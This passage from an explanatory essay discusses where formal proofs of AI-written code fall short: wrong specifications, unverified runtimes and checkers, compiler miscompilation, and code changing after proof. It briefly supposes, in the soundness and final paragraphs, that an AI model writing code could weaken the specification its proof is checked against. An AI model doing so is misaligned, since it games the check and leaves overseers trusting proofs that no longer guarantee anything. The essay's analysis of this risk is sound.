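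People make these mistakes too. While writing specifications for the standard library, contributors to the campaign found missing `unsafe` markings, incorrect safety comments and incorrect documentation of when functions panic. AI models can help find such mistakes. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), AI agents wrote most of the proofs for a processor design. The agents noticed that the specification of one part allowed behaviour it should have ruled out, gave examples and proposed the right fix. The researchers reviewed about 500 lines of definitions, which were much shorter than the proofs.

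Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that AI has made proofs so much easier to produce that specifications and models are now the bottleneck. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification but doesn't find the label "formally verified" reassuring, because people use it for many different things.

These objections are weaker for soundness than for most other properties. RustBelt takes the statement to prove from a library's public interface, so an AI model that writes the library has little freedom to weaken that statement. A sandbox's policy has no such standard source, so a proof can only show that the code follows whatever policy someone chose.

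### Faults outside the proof

Even a proof of the right statement can fail to protect a program if software the program depends on is faulty. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib, written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. The fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The proof about zlib could still be correct, because it didn't cover the runtime.

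Kleppmann's argument relies on a small, verified checker, which Kani lacks. Kani's users trust its translation from Rust, its model checker and its solver, and Cook and colleagues note that nobody has formally verified any of these. Years of testing and industrial use are good reasons to trust them, but people trust other well-tested software for the same kind of reasons.

Compilers are another weak point for proofs about source code. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) gave an AI agent known bugs that make LLVM, which the Rust compiler uses, produce incorrect machine code. The agent had up to four hours per bug to write a valid Rust program that triggered it, and the study kept the cases in which running the program confirmed the fault. A proof about such a program's source code would not describe what the processor does.

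Anthropic and Theorem avoid this problem by proving properties of the machine code itself, but they need an accurate model of the processor and operating system. Leip's team, which is doing similar work for x86, says its first proof assumes that the processor matches the one in the team's test machine, that Linux does not refuse requests for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. The proved statement also allows the program to crash during startup. These conditions are reasonable for a first result, but an attacker who already controls another program on the machine may be able to break some of them.

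Code also changes after someone has proved it correct, and the proof may no longer describe it, as happened with Wasmtime before the April bug in Cranelift. The standard-library campaign reduces this risk by rerunning every proof for each proposed change to its copy of the library, which it regularly updates to match the official one. If someone changed `<` to `<=` in a function with a suitable harness, the next run would fail. A proof can therefore protect against later edits better than a review, as long as the person or AI model making the edit can't also weaken the specification.
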